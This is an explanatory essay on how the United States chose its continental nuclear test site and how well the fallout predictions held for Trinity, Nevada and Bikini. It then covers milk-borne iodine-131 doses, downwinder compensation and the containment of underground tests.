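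To keep dust out of the fireball, Reines assumed a 200-foot tower, twice the height of Trinity's. He also proposed paving the ground beneath it, covering the centre with a grid of heavy timbers, and cleaning the area with a portable vacuum cleaner before the shot.

Reines then estimated the dose for people under the cloud, supposing that after an hour the radioactivity from a 100-kiloton bomb had spread evenly through a block of air 20 miles long, 10 miles wide and 5 miles high. Someone on the ground would receive about 0.5 roentgens in the following hour, five times the daily dose then considered acceptable. (The roentgen is an older unit of radiation exposure, roughly equal to the rem for the gamma rays in fallout.) But Reines called the even mixing artificial, since most of the radioactivity might stay in the top of the cloud, and he wanted an expert meteorologist to study this. He thought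 Trinity was as suitable as any other site, but he also thought nobody could yet say reliably whether a bomb could be exploded safely in the continental United States.

In 1948, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which handled nuclear weapons for all the services, chose the meteorologist Howard Hutchinson to study where tests could be held. Hutchinson was a navy captain who had been at Enewetak, and his study was called Project Nutmeg. The military asked him only whether tests were physically feasible. In his words, he was to find out "how, when, and where" they could take place without fallout harming the population physically or economically.

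Hutchinson's answer depended on two conditions. The first was a "properly engineered" site, with a prepared surface and a tower high enough that the explosion would dig no crater and draw up no soil or water. Most of the radioactivity would then rise to great heights and disperse. The second was suitable weather, with no rain, favourable winds and a stable atmosphere. He cited fallout measurements within 600 miles of Enewetak, which had stayed below the accepted limits except where rain had concentrated the fallout. This evidence was encouraging, but it came from only three shots on coral islands surrounded by ocean.

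Hutchinson preferred the dry south-west. He wrote that tests could take place there "during two-thirds of the year, fully 40% of the time, in perfect safety". If he meant 40% of the days in those eight months, that is about 97 days a year, and somebody would have to identify them correctly in advance. He also accepted that the prevailing winds would drop some radioactivity east of the site, but considered the amount negligible. His "perfect safety" therefore allowed for some fallout reaching people, in doses he thought harmless.

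For officials who wouldn't accept even that, he suggested the coast of North Carolina between Cape Hatteras and Cape Fear. The wind would carry the cloud out to sea and the Gulf Stream would remove what fell into the water, with "no possibility" of later effects through living things. Farther north, he saw problems with denser populations, valuable fisheries and currents that would keep radioactivity near the shore. Suitable weather would be less common in North Carolina, occurring 20% to 30% of the time during two-thirds of the year.

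A few years later, the *Review of Project NUTMEG* reassessed these conclusions using the results of actual tests. It found Hutchinson's meteorology broadly sound but called his promise of no harm to people, the economy or industry "extreme", because the tests had already done considerable harm to the photographic industry, whose film can be fogged by radioactive dust. It also rejected his claim that some American sites could guarantee no fallout on populated areas, saying that no site in North America could. The Carolina coast had the added problem that circling weather systems can bring air back from the sea within a day or two.

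The reviewer still thought Nevada was no more hazardous to people than any other site. So Hutchinson's comparison of regions proved much more reliable than his guarantees.

Some of the gaps in Nutmeg came from its narrow instructions. Hutchinson named no specific site, and one official noted that he had not considered land ownership, public relations, soil composition, safety, physical security or logistics in detail. Soil was a serious omission if Reines was right that dust determined how much fallout landed nearby.

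The AEC agreed with Hutchinson about the weather and the sea, but its officers flew over the Carolina coast and found that almost all the usable land was inhabited and developed. Sumner Pike, then acting chairman, pointed out that many people would have to move, some permanently, and that the government would have to control a lot of shipping during tests. In early March 1949, the AEC concluded that a continental site was "not desirable" except in a national emergency.

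Pike's objections applied to Carolina but not to the empty ranges of the south-west, where the obstacle seems to have been political. Lilienthal had written earlier that "policy and psychological considerations" weighed strongly against testing at home, but allowed that an emergency might change this.

### Korea and the new shortlist

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in January 1950 President Truman approved faster work on the hydrogen bomb. This made the next Pacific series, Greenhouse, more important. But when war broke out in Korea in June, the Secretary of Defense told the AEC that Greenhouse might have to wait, because the war was straining the armed forces. Less than three weeks after the fighting began, the AEC asked the Department of Defense to reopen the search for a continental site, and within another week the two agencies had a shortlist.

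This left very little time to learn anything new about fallout. The main change since March 1949 was that the United States might have nowhere else to test.

The military rejected Canada because of the expense, the short working season and the need for international negotiations. Alaska and Canada also had "wandering groups" such as trappers and prospectors, who would be hard to keep out. The coasts of Texas and North Carolina made the list of five but had no suitable government land, and acquiring some would take at least a year. In Texas, the prevailing winds also blew onshore. That left three military ranges, at Dugway in Utah, White Sands in New Mexico and Las Vegas in Nevada.

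In its December report, the AEC set out four criteria:

1. Radiological safety, which depended on sparse population and on weather that was both favourable and predictable.
2. Physical features. The AEC wanted several hundred square miles of fairly flat land, with 5 to 10 miles between firing points, a climate that allowed tests all year, and water for a camp of about 2,000 people.
3. Availability, which made land already under government control "almost mandatory".
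4. Operational facilities, such as roads, an airfield, electric power and a nearby town.

The AEC called radiological safety the most critical problem, but it also wrote that being close to Los Alamos was so desirable that it "could outweigh partial deficiencies in other respects". It acknowledged that sites in Alaska and elsewhere might be more remote, but set them aside because they would take too long to prepare. The AEC therefore sought the safest site among those it could use almost at once.

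It also re-examined the weather in Carolina. Hutchinson's favourable assessment was based on average conditions, but daily records showed that the weather seldom matched the average, so a test team might have waited a long time for a suitable day.

### Counting the people downwind

The 1950 population comparison looked decisive:

| Range | People downwind within 125 miles | Nearest large town |
|---|---|---|
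| Dugway, Utah | over 350,000 | Salt Lake City, counted |
| White Sands, New Mexico | over 15,000 | El Paso, just beyond 125 miles to the south |
| Las Vegas, Nevada | 4,100 | Las Vegas, not counted |

The AEC explained that it had compared sites by the number of people living at each one and in a 90-degree sector downwind, out to 125 miles. That sector covers about 12,300 square miles, roughly a sixth of the area that Warren had wanted empty. If people were spread evenly around a site, the method would leave out three-quarters of those living within 125 miles. Leaving them out is reasonable if the wind on the day of a test is certain to blow into the chosen sector. Otherwise, they are also at risk.

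Including Las Vegas makes the biggest difference to the counts. The town had about 25,000 inhabitants, according to the Nevada National Security Site, as the test site is now called. Adding them brings the Nevada total to about 29,100, nearly twice the figure for White Sands. But a slightly longer radius in every direction would have taken in El Paso and probably reversed the order again, so the lower count doesn't make White Sands the safer choice. Los Alamos was worried that the wind might turn toward El Paso. The Nevada range also had the widest arc across which an unexpected wind could blow without dropping fallout on a town. Dugway had by far the most people downwind with or without Las Vegas in the count, but the ranking of the other two sites depended on where the analysts drew the boundaries.

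The figure of 4,100 was also based on the bombs going off in the north-western part of the Nevada range. The AEC then asked the engineering firm Holmes and Narver to find a specific location, and the firm identified two. The North Site was about 35 miles south-east of the town of Tonopah. The South Site consisted of two valleys, Frenchman Flat and Yucca Flat.

The firm preferred the South Site because it was closer to supplies and an existing airfield, and hills hid it from public roads. None of the advantages Fehner and Gosling list for it concerned how many people lived nearby. Frenchman Flat was only 65 miles from the centre of Las Vegas, and the prevailing winter wind blew from the site towards the town. The AEC tested at the South Site, so the best-known number in the comparison was calculated for a different part of the range.

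The AEC still reported in December that the Nevada range had the fewest people downwind, but the main text of its report gives no numbers. The ranking may well have been correct for a wind blowing north or east. Forecasters then had to make sure no test took place in any other wind.

The 125-mile radius, drawn for an evacuation on ten hours' notice, also depended on the wind. At the 20 miles an hour that Reines assumed, a cloud would travel that far in just over six hours. If evacuating the outer part of the area took the full ten hours, it would have had to begin before the explosion.

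### The August 1950 meeting

On 1 August 1950, experts including the physicists Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met at Los Alamos to discuss the danger a continental test site would pose to people outside it. According to the abstract of Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Discussion of radiological hazards associated with a continental test site*, their main conclusion was that a 25-kiloton bomb could be fired from a tower without exposing anyone outside a half-circle of 100-mile radius to more than the "emergency tolerance dose" of 6 to 12 roentgens.

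The half-circle lay north and east of a line roughly from Las Vegas to Tonopah and covered about 15,700 square miles. The conclusion's assurance did not cover people living inside the half-circle. The experts were more cautious about the wind than the AEC was in its later population count, because they allowed for fallout across 180 degrees.

The dose limit was 60 to 120 times the daily dose that Reines had treated as acceptable, though it was meant for a single emergency. It was at most half the reactor advisers' later limit of 25 rems, but there was no separate limit for the population as a whole.

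The group expected measurable fallout outside the site even in good weather. It said the risk was that people would receive "a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe", and it did not expect anyone to be killed or even hurt.

This depended on forecasts. The group wanted meteorologists to choose the days and to predict the ten hours without rain "within 99.9% accuracy". The group was considering a single bomb, but the AEC went on to treat such tests as "a routine laboratory activity". Even if the forecasts were that accurate, with one in a thousand wrong, the chance of at least one wrong forecast over the 120 Nevada tests up to the end of 1958 would be about 11%.

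The experts also saw the first bomb as a way to check their estimate. If a 25-kiloton shot produced less fallout than they had predicted, they could judge the danger from larger weapons more realistically. The AEC adopted this approach in December, when it wrote that the limits on yield might eventually rise considerably as results came in. This is a sensible way to improve a hazard model, but it meant the first good test of the fallout predictions for Nevada would take place with people living downwind.

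### Truman's approval

Truman put off a decision when the Secretary of Defense raised the matter on 7 August. In September, the Joint Chiefs decided they could spare the resources for Greenhouse after all, and it stayed at Enewetak. One of its bombs was probably too large for a continental site anyway.

The immediate emergency was over, but the AEC kept pressing for a site in the United States because it did not want to depend on a single distant atoll again. In October, its new chairman, Gordon Dean, persuaded Truman that the tests planned for autumn 1951 needed a more secure and accessible site. Truman assigned the final search to the National Security Council. By then, most of those involved favoured the South Site.

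Their claims about its safety had also become more confident. In August, the experts had expected fallout outside the site. On 22 November, Los Alamos test officials wrote that the site offered "no foreseeable radiation hazards" for bombs of 25 kilotons and possibly 50. Fehner and Gosling describe no new measurements between August and November that would explain the change.

The AEC was somewhat more careful. It told the National Security Council that larger bombs and special tests would still need Enewetak or somewhere similarly remote, and it required recognised experts to examine the safety of each explosion separately. It was certain that tests of bombs up to 25 kilotons could stay within acceptable limits, and thought this probable for bombs up to 50 kilotons. It also promised a "substantial improvement in predicted safety" over Trinity, from higher towers, paved ground and a schedule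 flexible enough to allow waiting for good weather. This was a low standard, given what Warren had said about Trinity, but the AEC also claimed that Nevada was entirely acceptable in its own right for some of the most important tests.

The AEC approved the site on 12 December, while the Army Corps of Engineers was still working on a more thorough survey of the range, with results due later that month. Truman approved the site on 18 December. The AEC expected to need it within three months.

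The range was empty partly because of the government's own actions. Southern Paiute and Western Shoshone people had once lived in the area, but most had moved to towns or reservations by the early twentieth century. In 1941, the government went to court to take over the remaining grazing, homestead and mining claims for a gunnery range, and federal marshals removed the last people, so a 1950 population count included none of these former residents.

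### Semipalatinsk and Maralinga

In 1947, the Soviet Union chose a test site on the steppe of north-eastern Kazakhstan. Kazakh herders and villagers lived on the surrounding steppe, and the city of Semipalatinsk, with more than 100,000 people, was about 150 kilometres to the east. Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, is nevertheless often reported to have called the area uninhabited. Much less is publicly known about how Soviet planners compared possible sites than about the American choice, so it is hard to tell whether they considered these residents and accepted the risk or left them out of the comparison.

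Britain had no comparable empty land at home and tested its first bombs in Australia. It held two tests in 1953 at Emu Field, deep in the South Australian desert, but found the site too difficult to supply. The replacement, Maralinga, was farther south and close to the transcontinental railway. Britain exploded seven nuclear bombs there in 1956 and 1957.

Aboriginal people had long lived on the land around Maralinga and travelled across it. The authorities had resettled many of them at Yalata, nearer the coast, and tried to keep them from returning. The Australian constitution at the time excluded Aboriginal people from official population counts, so an official figure could make inhabited country look empty. A couple of patrol officers had to search an enormous area for people and warn them away. In May 1957, soldiers at Maralinga found a family of four who had camped beside the crater from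 one of the previous year's explosions.

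## How well did the fallout predictions hold?

The plan for Nevada depended on forecasters predicting before each shot where the fallout would land. They kept the heaviest fallout off the nearest towns, partly through luck. The forecasts for Trinity and the Pacific were much worse. Forecasters also paid little attention to contaminated milk, which gave many children their largest dose.

### How to forecast fallout

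A forecaster started from the expected yield, which determines how much radioactivity a bomb makes and, together with the weather, how high its cloud rises. The radioactivity then comes down on particles of many sizes. These drop through several layers of air, each with its own wind, and the coarse ones drop fastest, so the plume equation is little use here. The distance a particle drifts in each layer is

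drift = wind speed × thickness of the layer ÷ falling speed

and the forecaster adds up the drifts, allowing for their directions.

Suppose a particle starts at 12,000 metres and falls at 1 metre per second. The wind blows east at 20 metres per second in the upper half of its fall and north at 10 metres per second in the lower half. The particle spends 6,000 seconds in each half, so it lands 120 km east and 60 km north of the explosion after 3 hours and 20 minutes. A finer particle that falls half as fast lands twice as far away in the same direction, 240 km east and 120 km north. If the upper wind turns by 10 degrees, the first particle lands about 21 km from the predicted spot and the second about 42 km.

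Weather balloons supplied the wind data for the predictions. Officials could postpone a shot if the predicted fallout track crossed a town or rain was likely along it. Fehner and Gosling describe the delays to Climax, a large bomb dropped from an aircraft over Nevada in June 1953. Officials first postponed it because of cloud. On the second attempt, the bomber was already in the air when the winds shifted towards Salt Lake City and rain there became more likely, so they postponed the shot again. Climax exploded two days later, more than 1,300 feet above the ground, and dropped much less fallout outside the site than two smaller bombs did that spring.

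Forecasters could measure the wind, but they relied on the weapons designers to predict the yield, and those predictions were sometimes far off. For Trinity, the table below uses 24.8 kilotons, a recent estimate that *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026) adopted in place of the older 21.

| Test | Expected yield (kilotons) | Actual yield (kilotons) | Actual ÷ expected |
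|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | 4 | 24.8 | 6.2 |
| Simon, 1953 | about 36 | 43 | 1.2 |
| Climax, 1953 | 70 | 61 | 0.9 |
| Bravo, 1954 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 |

A bomb that is bigger than expected makes more fallout and sends its cloud higher, where the wind may blow in another direction.

### Trinity, 1945

Trinity's source term was therefore wrong by a factor of about six. Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, had preferred other days in July for the test, but President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted the result. Thunderstorms delayed the test, and the bomb went off at 5.29 a.m. on 16 July. The cloud moved north-east over ranches and small towns.

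The army had evacuation plans but moved nobody. The US Centers for Disease Control later concluded that residents had no warning before the test and no information about health hazards afterwards (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). Exposure rates in public areas reached 10,000 times the level now allowed.

Officials' decisions did more harm than errors in the forecast, because a correct yield prediction would have protected people only if officials had been willing to warn or move them. The planners also focused mainly on radiation from the ground and the passing cloud, but many ranch families drank rainwater collected from their roofs and milk from their own cows.

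Some of the fallout went much farther. Strawboard made in Indiana and Iowa, about 1,000 miles away, turned out to be radioactive when manufacturers used it to pack X-ray film. Philippe and colleagues call this one of the earliest documented signs of Trinity's distant effects.

### Baker, 1946

The underwater Baker shot at Bikini on 25 July 1946 went wrong even though the yield was about what the designers expected and the islanders had left. The bomb exploded 90 feet down in the lagoon, and the water trapped much of the radioactivity that an explosion in the air would have carried upwards. A huge column of water rose and collapsed, spreading radioactive spray across the target ships.

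The planners had expected contaminated water, but they had not expected the spray to coat most of the fleet, and they had no plan for cleaning the ships. Sailors hosed and scrubbed the decks with little success until the navy gave up in August. The government later cancelled the third test in the series.

The mistake in the source term was about how the radioactivity would leave the explosion, not how much there would be. It also created a route of exposure that Bikini's remoteness could not prevent, because the people at risk were the crews the navy sent back on board.

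### Harry, 1953

In the spring of 1953, the AEC fired eleven shots in Nevada in the Upshot-Knothole series. The seventh, Simon, was a fifth larger than predicted. Its fallout missed the towns, as planned, but crossed two highways, where monitors checked nearly 400 vehicles and sent about 50 to be washed. The AEC later estimated the potential dose in some thinly populated places at up to 10 roentgens. The day after the shot, rain near Troy, New York, more than 2,000 miles away, brought down enough radioactivity for a potential dose of 2 roentgens.

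The ninth shot, Harry, had a yield of 32 kilotons. Officials considered the weather on 19 May "perfectly satisfactory", but a slight change in the wind moved the fallout north, onto St. George, Utah. Shortly after 9 a.m., after hearing of a reading of 0.3 roentgens per hour, a monitor told local officials that people should take cover. Residents were back on the streets by noon. Health officials estimated that someone in the town could receive up to 6 roentgens over a lifetime.

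We can check that estimate with a standard rule. Radiation from fallout fades roughly in proportion to t^−1.2, where t is the time since the explosion, so a sevenfold increase in t cuts it about tenfold. Adding up everything from time t onwards gives

remaining lifetime dose = 5 × R × t

where R is the reading in roentgens per hour and t is in hours. If the reading at St. George came about four hours after the shot, the answer is 5 × 0.3 × 4 = 6 roentgens.

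By the same rule, only about a tenth of that dose arrived between nine and noon. Staying indoors for those hours kept people out of the falling dust but could not have prevented most of the radiation from the ground. Someone who was outdoors the whole time would have received about 4.3 roentgens within 13 weeks, slightly above the AEC's off-site limit of 3.9 for that period. Walls would have brought most people's dose below the limit.

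The predictions erred mainly on the weather. St. George is about 135 miles from the firing area, so a change of only 10 degrees in the overall drift direction moves the fallout track there by about 23 miles. The August 1950 prediction of at most 6 to 12 roentgens beyond 100 miles held up fairly well, even though Harry was somewhat larger than the bomb it assumed. But 6 to 12 roentgens was an emergency dose, and the AEC reached 6 roentgens in a single series of tests.

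The site survey did less well. Its 125-mile radius stopped just short of St. George, which had about 4,500 people, more than the survey's total downwind count for Nevada.

### Bravo, 1954

Bravo, fired at Bikini on 1 March 1954, was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, largely because they had thought one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The planners thought fallout outside the immediate area was possible but unlikely, partly because Mike, a hydrogen bomb fired at Enewetak in 1952, had caused no serious problems. They drew a danger zone that left out Rongelap, an inhabited atoll less than 100 miles east of Bikini.

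The fallout drifted east. On Rongerik, 133 nautical miles from the explosion, 28 American servicemen received an estimated 40 to 98 roentgens before the air force removed them on 2 March. The 82 people on Rongelap were not evacuated until the next day and received an estimated 100 to 125 roentgens. They soon had low blood counts, skin lesions and hair loss.

The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, was just outside the danger zone. White flakes began falling on it about three hours after the explosion. American officials learned it had been there only when it reached home two weeks later. Its 23 crewmen had received between 130 and 450 roentgens, and one died of hepatitis within months.

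The yield was only part of the cause. If the dose is roughly proportional to yield, a 6-megaton explosion in the same winds would still have given the people of Rongelap 40 to 50 roentgens, several times the emergency dose the experts had accepted for Nevada. This comparison is rough, because a smaller cloud would have met somewhat different winds. At a briefing the night before, forecasters had described the winds as less favourable than earlier in the day, but the commanders kept to the schedule when they could have waited or evacuated Rongelap first.

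After Bravo, the planners waited for suitable weather, which delayed the next shot, Romeo, by two weeks. They also expanded the danger zone from 67,000 to 570,000 square miles, about twice the size of Texas. This increase was proportionally much larger than the error in yield, which suggests that they had also lost confidence in their forecasts of where fallout would go.

Forty years after the Bravo test, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, screened 3,709 Marshall Islanders born before it, about 60% of those still alive. They diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers. Careful screening finds cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed, so we can't tell from this number alone how many fallout caused.

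### Milk

Fallout contains iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that loses half its radioactivity every eight days. It settles on grass over a wide area, and cows that graze there pass some of it into their milk. The human body concentrates iodine in the thyroid, a small gland in the neck. A young child's thyroid is much smaller than an adult's, so the same amount of iodine gives it a far higher dose. Young children also tend to drink more milk.

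Radioactive decay protects people much less from this pathway than from radiation off the ground. Between one hour and ten days after an explosion, total radiation falls about 700-fold under the t^−1.2 rule. Over the same ten days, iodine-131 falls only to 42% of its starting amount. After several days crossing the country, a cloud may be almost harmless to someone standing under it but still contaminate the pasture if it rains.

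Measurements from the French tests in the Pacific show how much external and thyroid doses can differ. *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* reports that external radiation from the 1966 tests gave people in Australia a dose of about 0.0044 milligrays. (A milligray is a tenth of a rad, and for this kind of radiation a rad is about the same as a rem.) A one-year-old there who drank cow's milk received about 0.43 milligrays to the thyroid, nearly 100 times as much. The doses are small, but Australia is thousands of kilometres from the test site, and children in Madagascar received about half as much.

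Counting the people near a site can't reveal this kind of risk. The danger depends on where rain meets the fallout cloud, where cows are grazing and where dairies sell the milk, which can be in any direction, not just downwind.

### The dose studies

The National Cancer Institute (NCI) published its study of iodine-131 from the Nevada tests in 1997. Nobody had measured the iodine directly across the country during the tests, so the NCI estimated it from readings of total radioactivity. Technicians had taken those readings from sheets of sticky film, put out at 40 to 95 stations to catch falling dust. The NCI filled in the gaps between stations to cover 3,094 counties, then worked out how much iodine would have reached people, mainly through milk.

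The average thyroid dose nationwide was about 2 rads, and young children received several times that. The highest county averages, roughly 12 to 16 rads, were in Montana and Idaho, hundreds of miles beyond the area of the site survey. The institute estimated that the exposure would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of those exposed, with a range from 11,000 to 212,000. The harm was substantial even at the low end of that range, but its size is uncertain. Most thyroid cancers are treatable, so there would be far fewer deaths than cases.

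A study of schoolchildren near the site provides stronger evidence than a comparison between counties, because it took account of what each child ate. *Childhood Thyroid Radioiodine Exposure and Subsequent Infertility in the Intermountain Fallout Cohort* describes how federal researchers began following 4,818 of these children in Utah, Nevada and Arizona in 1965. The researchers later asked parents about the milk and vegetables their children had consumed to calculate individual doses, and in 1993 they reported that thyroid tumours were associated with exposure to radioactive iodine. However, the dose calculations relied on parents remembering their children's diets from about 30 years earlier.

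The NCI's study of Trinity, published in 2020, had even less data. Its researchers interviewed 210 New Mexicans aged over 70 about their diet, housing and water in the 1940s. They estimated doses for the first year after the test by district, age and ethnic group, including doses from contaminated dust, water, milk and vegetables. They then applied standard risk figures to everyone living in the state in 1945, about 580,000 people.

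National Cancer Institute researchers concluded that the Trinity test had caused "perhaps several hundred cancers", mostly of the thyroid, according to a summary quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NCI Virtual Briefing on results from the Study to Estimate Radiation Doses*. JD Supra gives the range as 290 to 1,000 cancers, while Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *National Cancer Institute Continues Federal Government’s False Narrative about Trinity Test* gives it as zero to 1,000 for 1945 to 2034. Concerned Citizens also objects that 210 interviews are far too few for the whole state.

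The interviews were meant to establish what people ate, so they had to be typical and accurate but didn't need to cover a large share of the population. According to the Santa Fe New Mexican's *Up to 1,000 ‘downwinders’ likely got cancer from Trinity test, study says* (2020), the researchers conceded that elderly people's memories of their diet are not wholly reliable. New Mexico also had no cancer registry until the late 1960s. Even with a perfect registry, the extra cases would be hard to detect, because 1,000 extra cancers among 580,000 people is one for every 580 residents, while ordinary cancer affects a large fraction of any population. The researchers therefore calculated the number of extra cancers from doses, and it can't be checked by counting patients.

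The Daily Herald reports that the highest estimated doses were in Torrance and Guadalupe counties. Almost all of both counties lies outside the 40-mile radius in which army agents had mapped the residents.

Philippe and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint and a 2026 journal version, recalculated the fallout from 94 tests using the actual yields and a modern reconstruction of the weather. For each test, they released nine million simulated particles from the cloud and followed them for ten days. In this calculation, Trinity's fallout reached 46 of the 48 contiguous states, all but Washington and Oregon. They repeated the calculation with ten slightly different versions of the weather, and the fallout reached 45 or 46 states each time. They did not calculate doses, so the results show how far the radioactivity travelled but not where it harmed anyone.

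To test their method, they compared 51 Nevada shots with the NCI's county estimates:

| | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shots on towers | 97% | 59% |
| Shots in the air, standard particle sizes | 10% | 1% |
| Shots in the air, wider range of sizes | 99% | 64% |

With the standard sizes for bombs exploded in the air, the calculated fallout was typically about 40 times too low. The researchers chose the wider range because it fitted the NCI's figures best, so the good agreement in the last row is not an independent test, though they cite separate measurements that support the wider range. The row for towers is more convincing because they changed nothing there.

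Even with the known yield and the actual weather, the calculation came within a factor of two of the NCI's figure in only about three out of five counties. Some of that disagreement must come from errors in the NCI's estimates. But a forecaster in 1953 knew neither the final yield nor the final winds, and could hardly have promised any particular town a dose estimate accurate to within a factor of two.

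### What officials said, and what they knew

The AEC defended itself by saying that doses outside the site were too low to hurt anyone and that it took every precaution. This persuaded Douglas Stringfellow, a Utah congressman who had complained after the Harry test. Two weeks after visiting the test site, he reported that he had told his constituents the radiation "could not have any adverse effect on their physical well-being".

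In private, officials were less certain. In May 1953, an AEC committee on the future of the site credited "good fortune" with keeping readings in inhabited places within the limits. It recommended a maximum of 35 kilotons for bombs on towers and 50 kilotons for bombs exploded in the air. The same month, the AEC approved the Climax shot, which was expected to yield 70 kilotons. President Eisenhower authorised it reluctantly, complaining that officials should have asked him three months earlier.

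They also knew about the risk from milk. After Harry, the monitor in St. George worried that cows would eat contaminated plants, and considered taking samples from local dairies. He bought some milk from shops instead, to avoid causing alarm. This was a bad choice, because the remedy was simple. Parents only needed to be told to give their children tinned or powdered milk for eight weeks. That is seven half-lives of iodine-131, so the switch would have avoided over 99% of the iodine still to come.

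The dispute over dead sheep was similar. Several thousand sheep from flocks that had wintered near the site died in the spring of 1953. In June, an AEC official told the commissioners that some of the sheep examined had radiation burns in their nostrils and on their backs, and a Los Alamos veterinarian concluded that the AEC had "contributed to great losses". The evidence was mixed, because the year was dry, the sheep were underfed, and thyroid tests at an AEC laboratory suggested no radiation damage. But the AEC's public report of January 1954 said that radiation could not account for the deaths, and left out the disagreement.

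The farmers lost their case in 1956. In 1982, the same judge set aside his decision because he found that the government had withheld information, but an appeal court reversed the 1982 ruling the following year.

After Bravo, an AEC official laid its fallout pattern over a map of the eastern United States, with Washington as the target. The lifetime dose in New York would have been over 500 roentgens, enough to kill half the people fully exposed. The AEC classified the map as secret, and few people saw it, even inside the government.

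Officials had a serious reason to keep testing. The 1953 series helped Los Alamos design a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and the Soviet Union announced its own hydrogen bomb that August. Officials also lacked the later studies of thyroid disease. These points support running some risk, but they don't justify telling people downwind that there was none, when the AEC's own staff were worried about fallout in milk and its committee thought the AEC had been lucky.

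### Compensation

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. Under the original law, the government approved 27,311 claims from downwinders, people who had lived in areas exposed to fallout from tests inside the United States. It paid them $50,000 each, or about $1.37 billion in total. These figures come from the Department of Justice's *AWARDS TO DATE 04/20/2026* (2026).

The law did not cover New Mexico, even though, according to the National Security Archive, the state's counties had higher exposures than others that were covered. The law lapsed in 2024. Congress renewed and widened it in July 2025, making people from the area around Trinity eligible 80 years after the test (Axios, *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later*, 2025). Downwinders now receive $100,000.

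By 17 November 2026, the government had awarded more than $1 billion under the renewed law, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Surpasses $1B In Awards Under Reauthorized Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2026). It had received over 67,000 claims and approved over 14,000. The law also covers uranium workers, people who took part in tests, and people who lived near waste from the wartime bomb project, so only some of the awards are for fallout. As of April, downwinders accounted for about 58% of the money awarded.

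A downwinder has to show only residence and one of the listed diseases, and the law presumes the exposure, so the number of awards doesn't measure how many people fallout harmed. In New Mexico, the residence requirement is one year between 1944 and November 1962, according to the Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium. Presuming exposure inevitably means paying some people who would have become ill anyway, but the alternative is to demand proof of individual doses that nobody measured. The scheme doesn't cover the people of Rongelap because Bravo took place in the Pacific, and a separate settlement in 1986 set up a $150 million fund for the Marshall Islands.

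The deadline for claims is 31 December 2027. Obee (2026), in *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*, describes a bill introduced in August 2026 that would extend the deadline to 2042, raise payments to $150,000 and add several places to the downwinder scheme. One of them is Montana, which had some of the highest iodine doses in the NCI's 1997 study.

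## Can burial replace distance?

A bomb that explodes deep enough underground sends no fallout over people nearby, so their safety depends on the rock rather than on a wind forecast. The AEC's first attempt to contain a nuclear explosion completely, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, succeeded. In 1963, the United States signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The treaty also banned underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, so a bad leak could break international law as well as endanger people.

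### How an explosion seals itself in

We might expect an explosion that can vaporise rock to burst through to the surface. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study for Congress, has a chapter on why this rarely happens, *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*. It divides the process into stages:

1. Within tens of milliseconds, the explosion turns the nearest rock into a bubble of steam and other gases at enormous pressure. The bubble pushes the rock outwards and opens a cavity.
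2. Within a few tenths of a second, the gas has expanded so much that it can't push the rock any farther.
3. The rock around the cavity springs back and locks together, much as the stones of an arch press against each other. Engineers call this ring of squeezed rock the containment cage. It presses inwards harder than the gas presses outwards, which closes cracks and stops new ones from forming.
4. After a few seconds, molten rock starts to collect and harden at the bottom of the cavity, trapping most of the radioactive material.
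5. Minutes to days later, the gas has cooled and can no longer hold up the roof, which falls in. The collapse works its way upwards and leaves a column of rubble called a chimney, sometimes with a crater at the top. Steam condenses on the cold rubble, so it no longer drives other gases towards the surface.

Gas can escape through the shaft used to lower the bomb, so before the test engineers fill the shaft with gravel, sand and solid plugs, called stemming. They also block the 50 to 250 instrument cables, because gas can travel inside them. The plugs force any rising gas sideways into the rock, where empty pores soak it up.

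The rock doesn't have to be strong. Many bombs have stayed contained in loose sediment, but water-soaked clay is too weak to support a containment cage. Engineers tested underground for more than a decade before they had a physical theory of containment, and until then they attributed their successes to a "mystical magical membrane".

### How deep is deep enough?

The American rule of thumb is

depth = 400 × ∛Y

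where the depth is in feet and Y is the yield in kilotons. The cube root of 8 is 2, so an 8-kiloton bomb needs 800 feet. The radius of the cavity also grows with the cube root of the yield, at about 55 × ∛Y. An 8-kiloton bomb makes a cavity about 110 feet in radius, which leaves some 690 feet of rock above it.

Every bomb is buried at least 600 feet deep, however small it is. A statistical study found that explosions at 600 feet or more were about half as likely to leak as those at less than 500 feet, even when both were equally deep relative to their yield.

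The number 400 came from trial and error. After Rainier, engineers thought 300 would be enough. The next few tests were deeper than that only because tunnels were easier to dig lower in the mountain. In October 1958, they fired a test called Blanca at exactly the depth the formula gave, and the explosion broke through to the surface. They added a few hundred feet as a safety margin and later settled on 400.

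In the rule, Y is the largest yield the bomb could physically produce, which can be much higher than the yield its designers expect. Using the maximum guards against surprises like Trinity and Bravo, provided the designers know what it is.

### Baneberry

On 18 December 1970, the AEC fired a test called Baneberry in Nevada. Terhune, Glenn and colleagues (1979) give its yield as 10 kilotons and its depth as 278 metres (912 feet). The rule gives 862 feet for 10 kilotons, so the bomb was about 50 feet deeper than the rule required. A maximum yield of just 12 kilotons would have eliminated that margin.

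A crack opened in the ground near the shaft, and radioactive gas and dust poured out. About 6.7 million curies of radioactivity escaped, which was 6% of what the bomb had produced and about two-thirds of what a 1-kiloton explosion above ground produces. Monitors tracked the gas and dust as far as the Canadian border. Atomic Archive's *Baneberry* puts the release of iodine-131, the main hazard in milk, at 80,000 curies.

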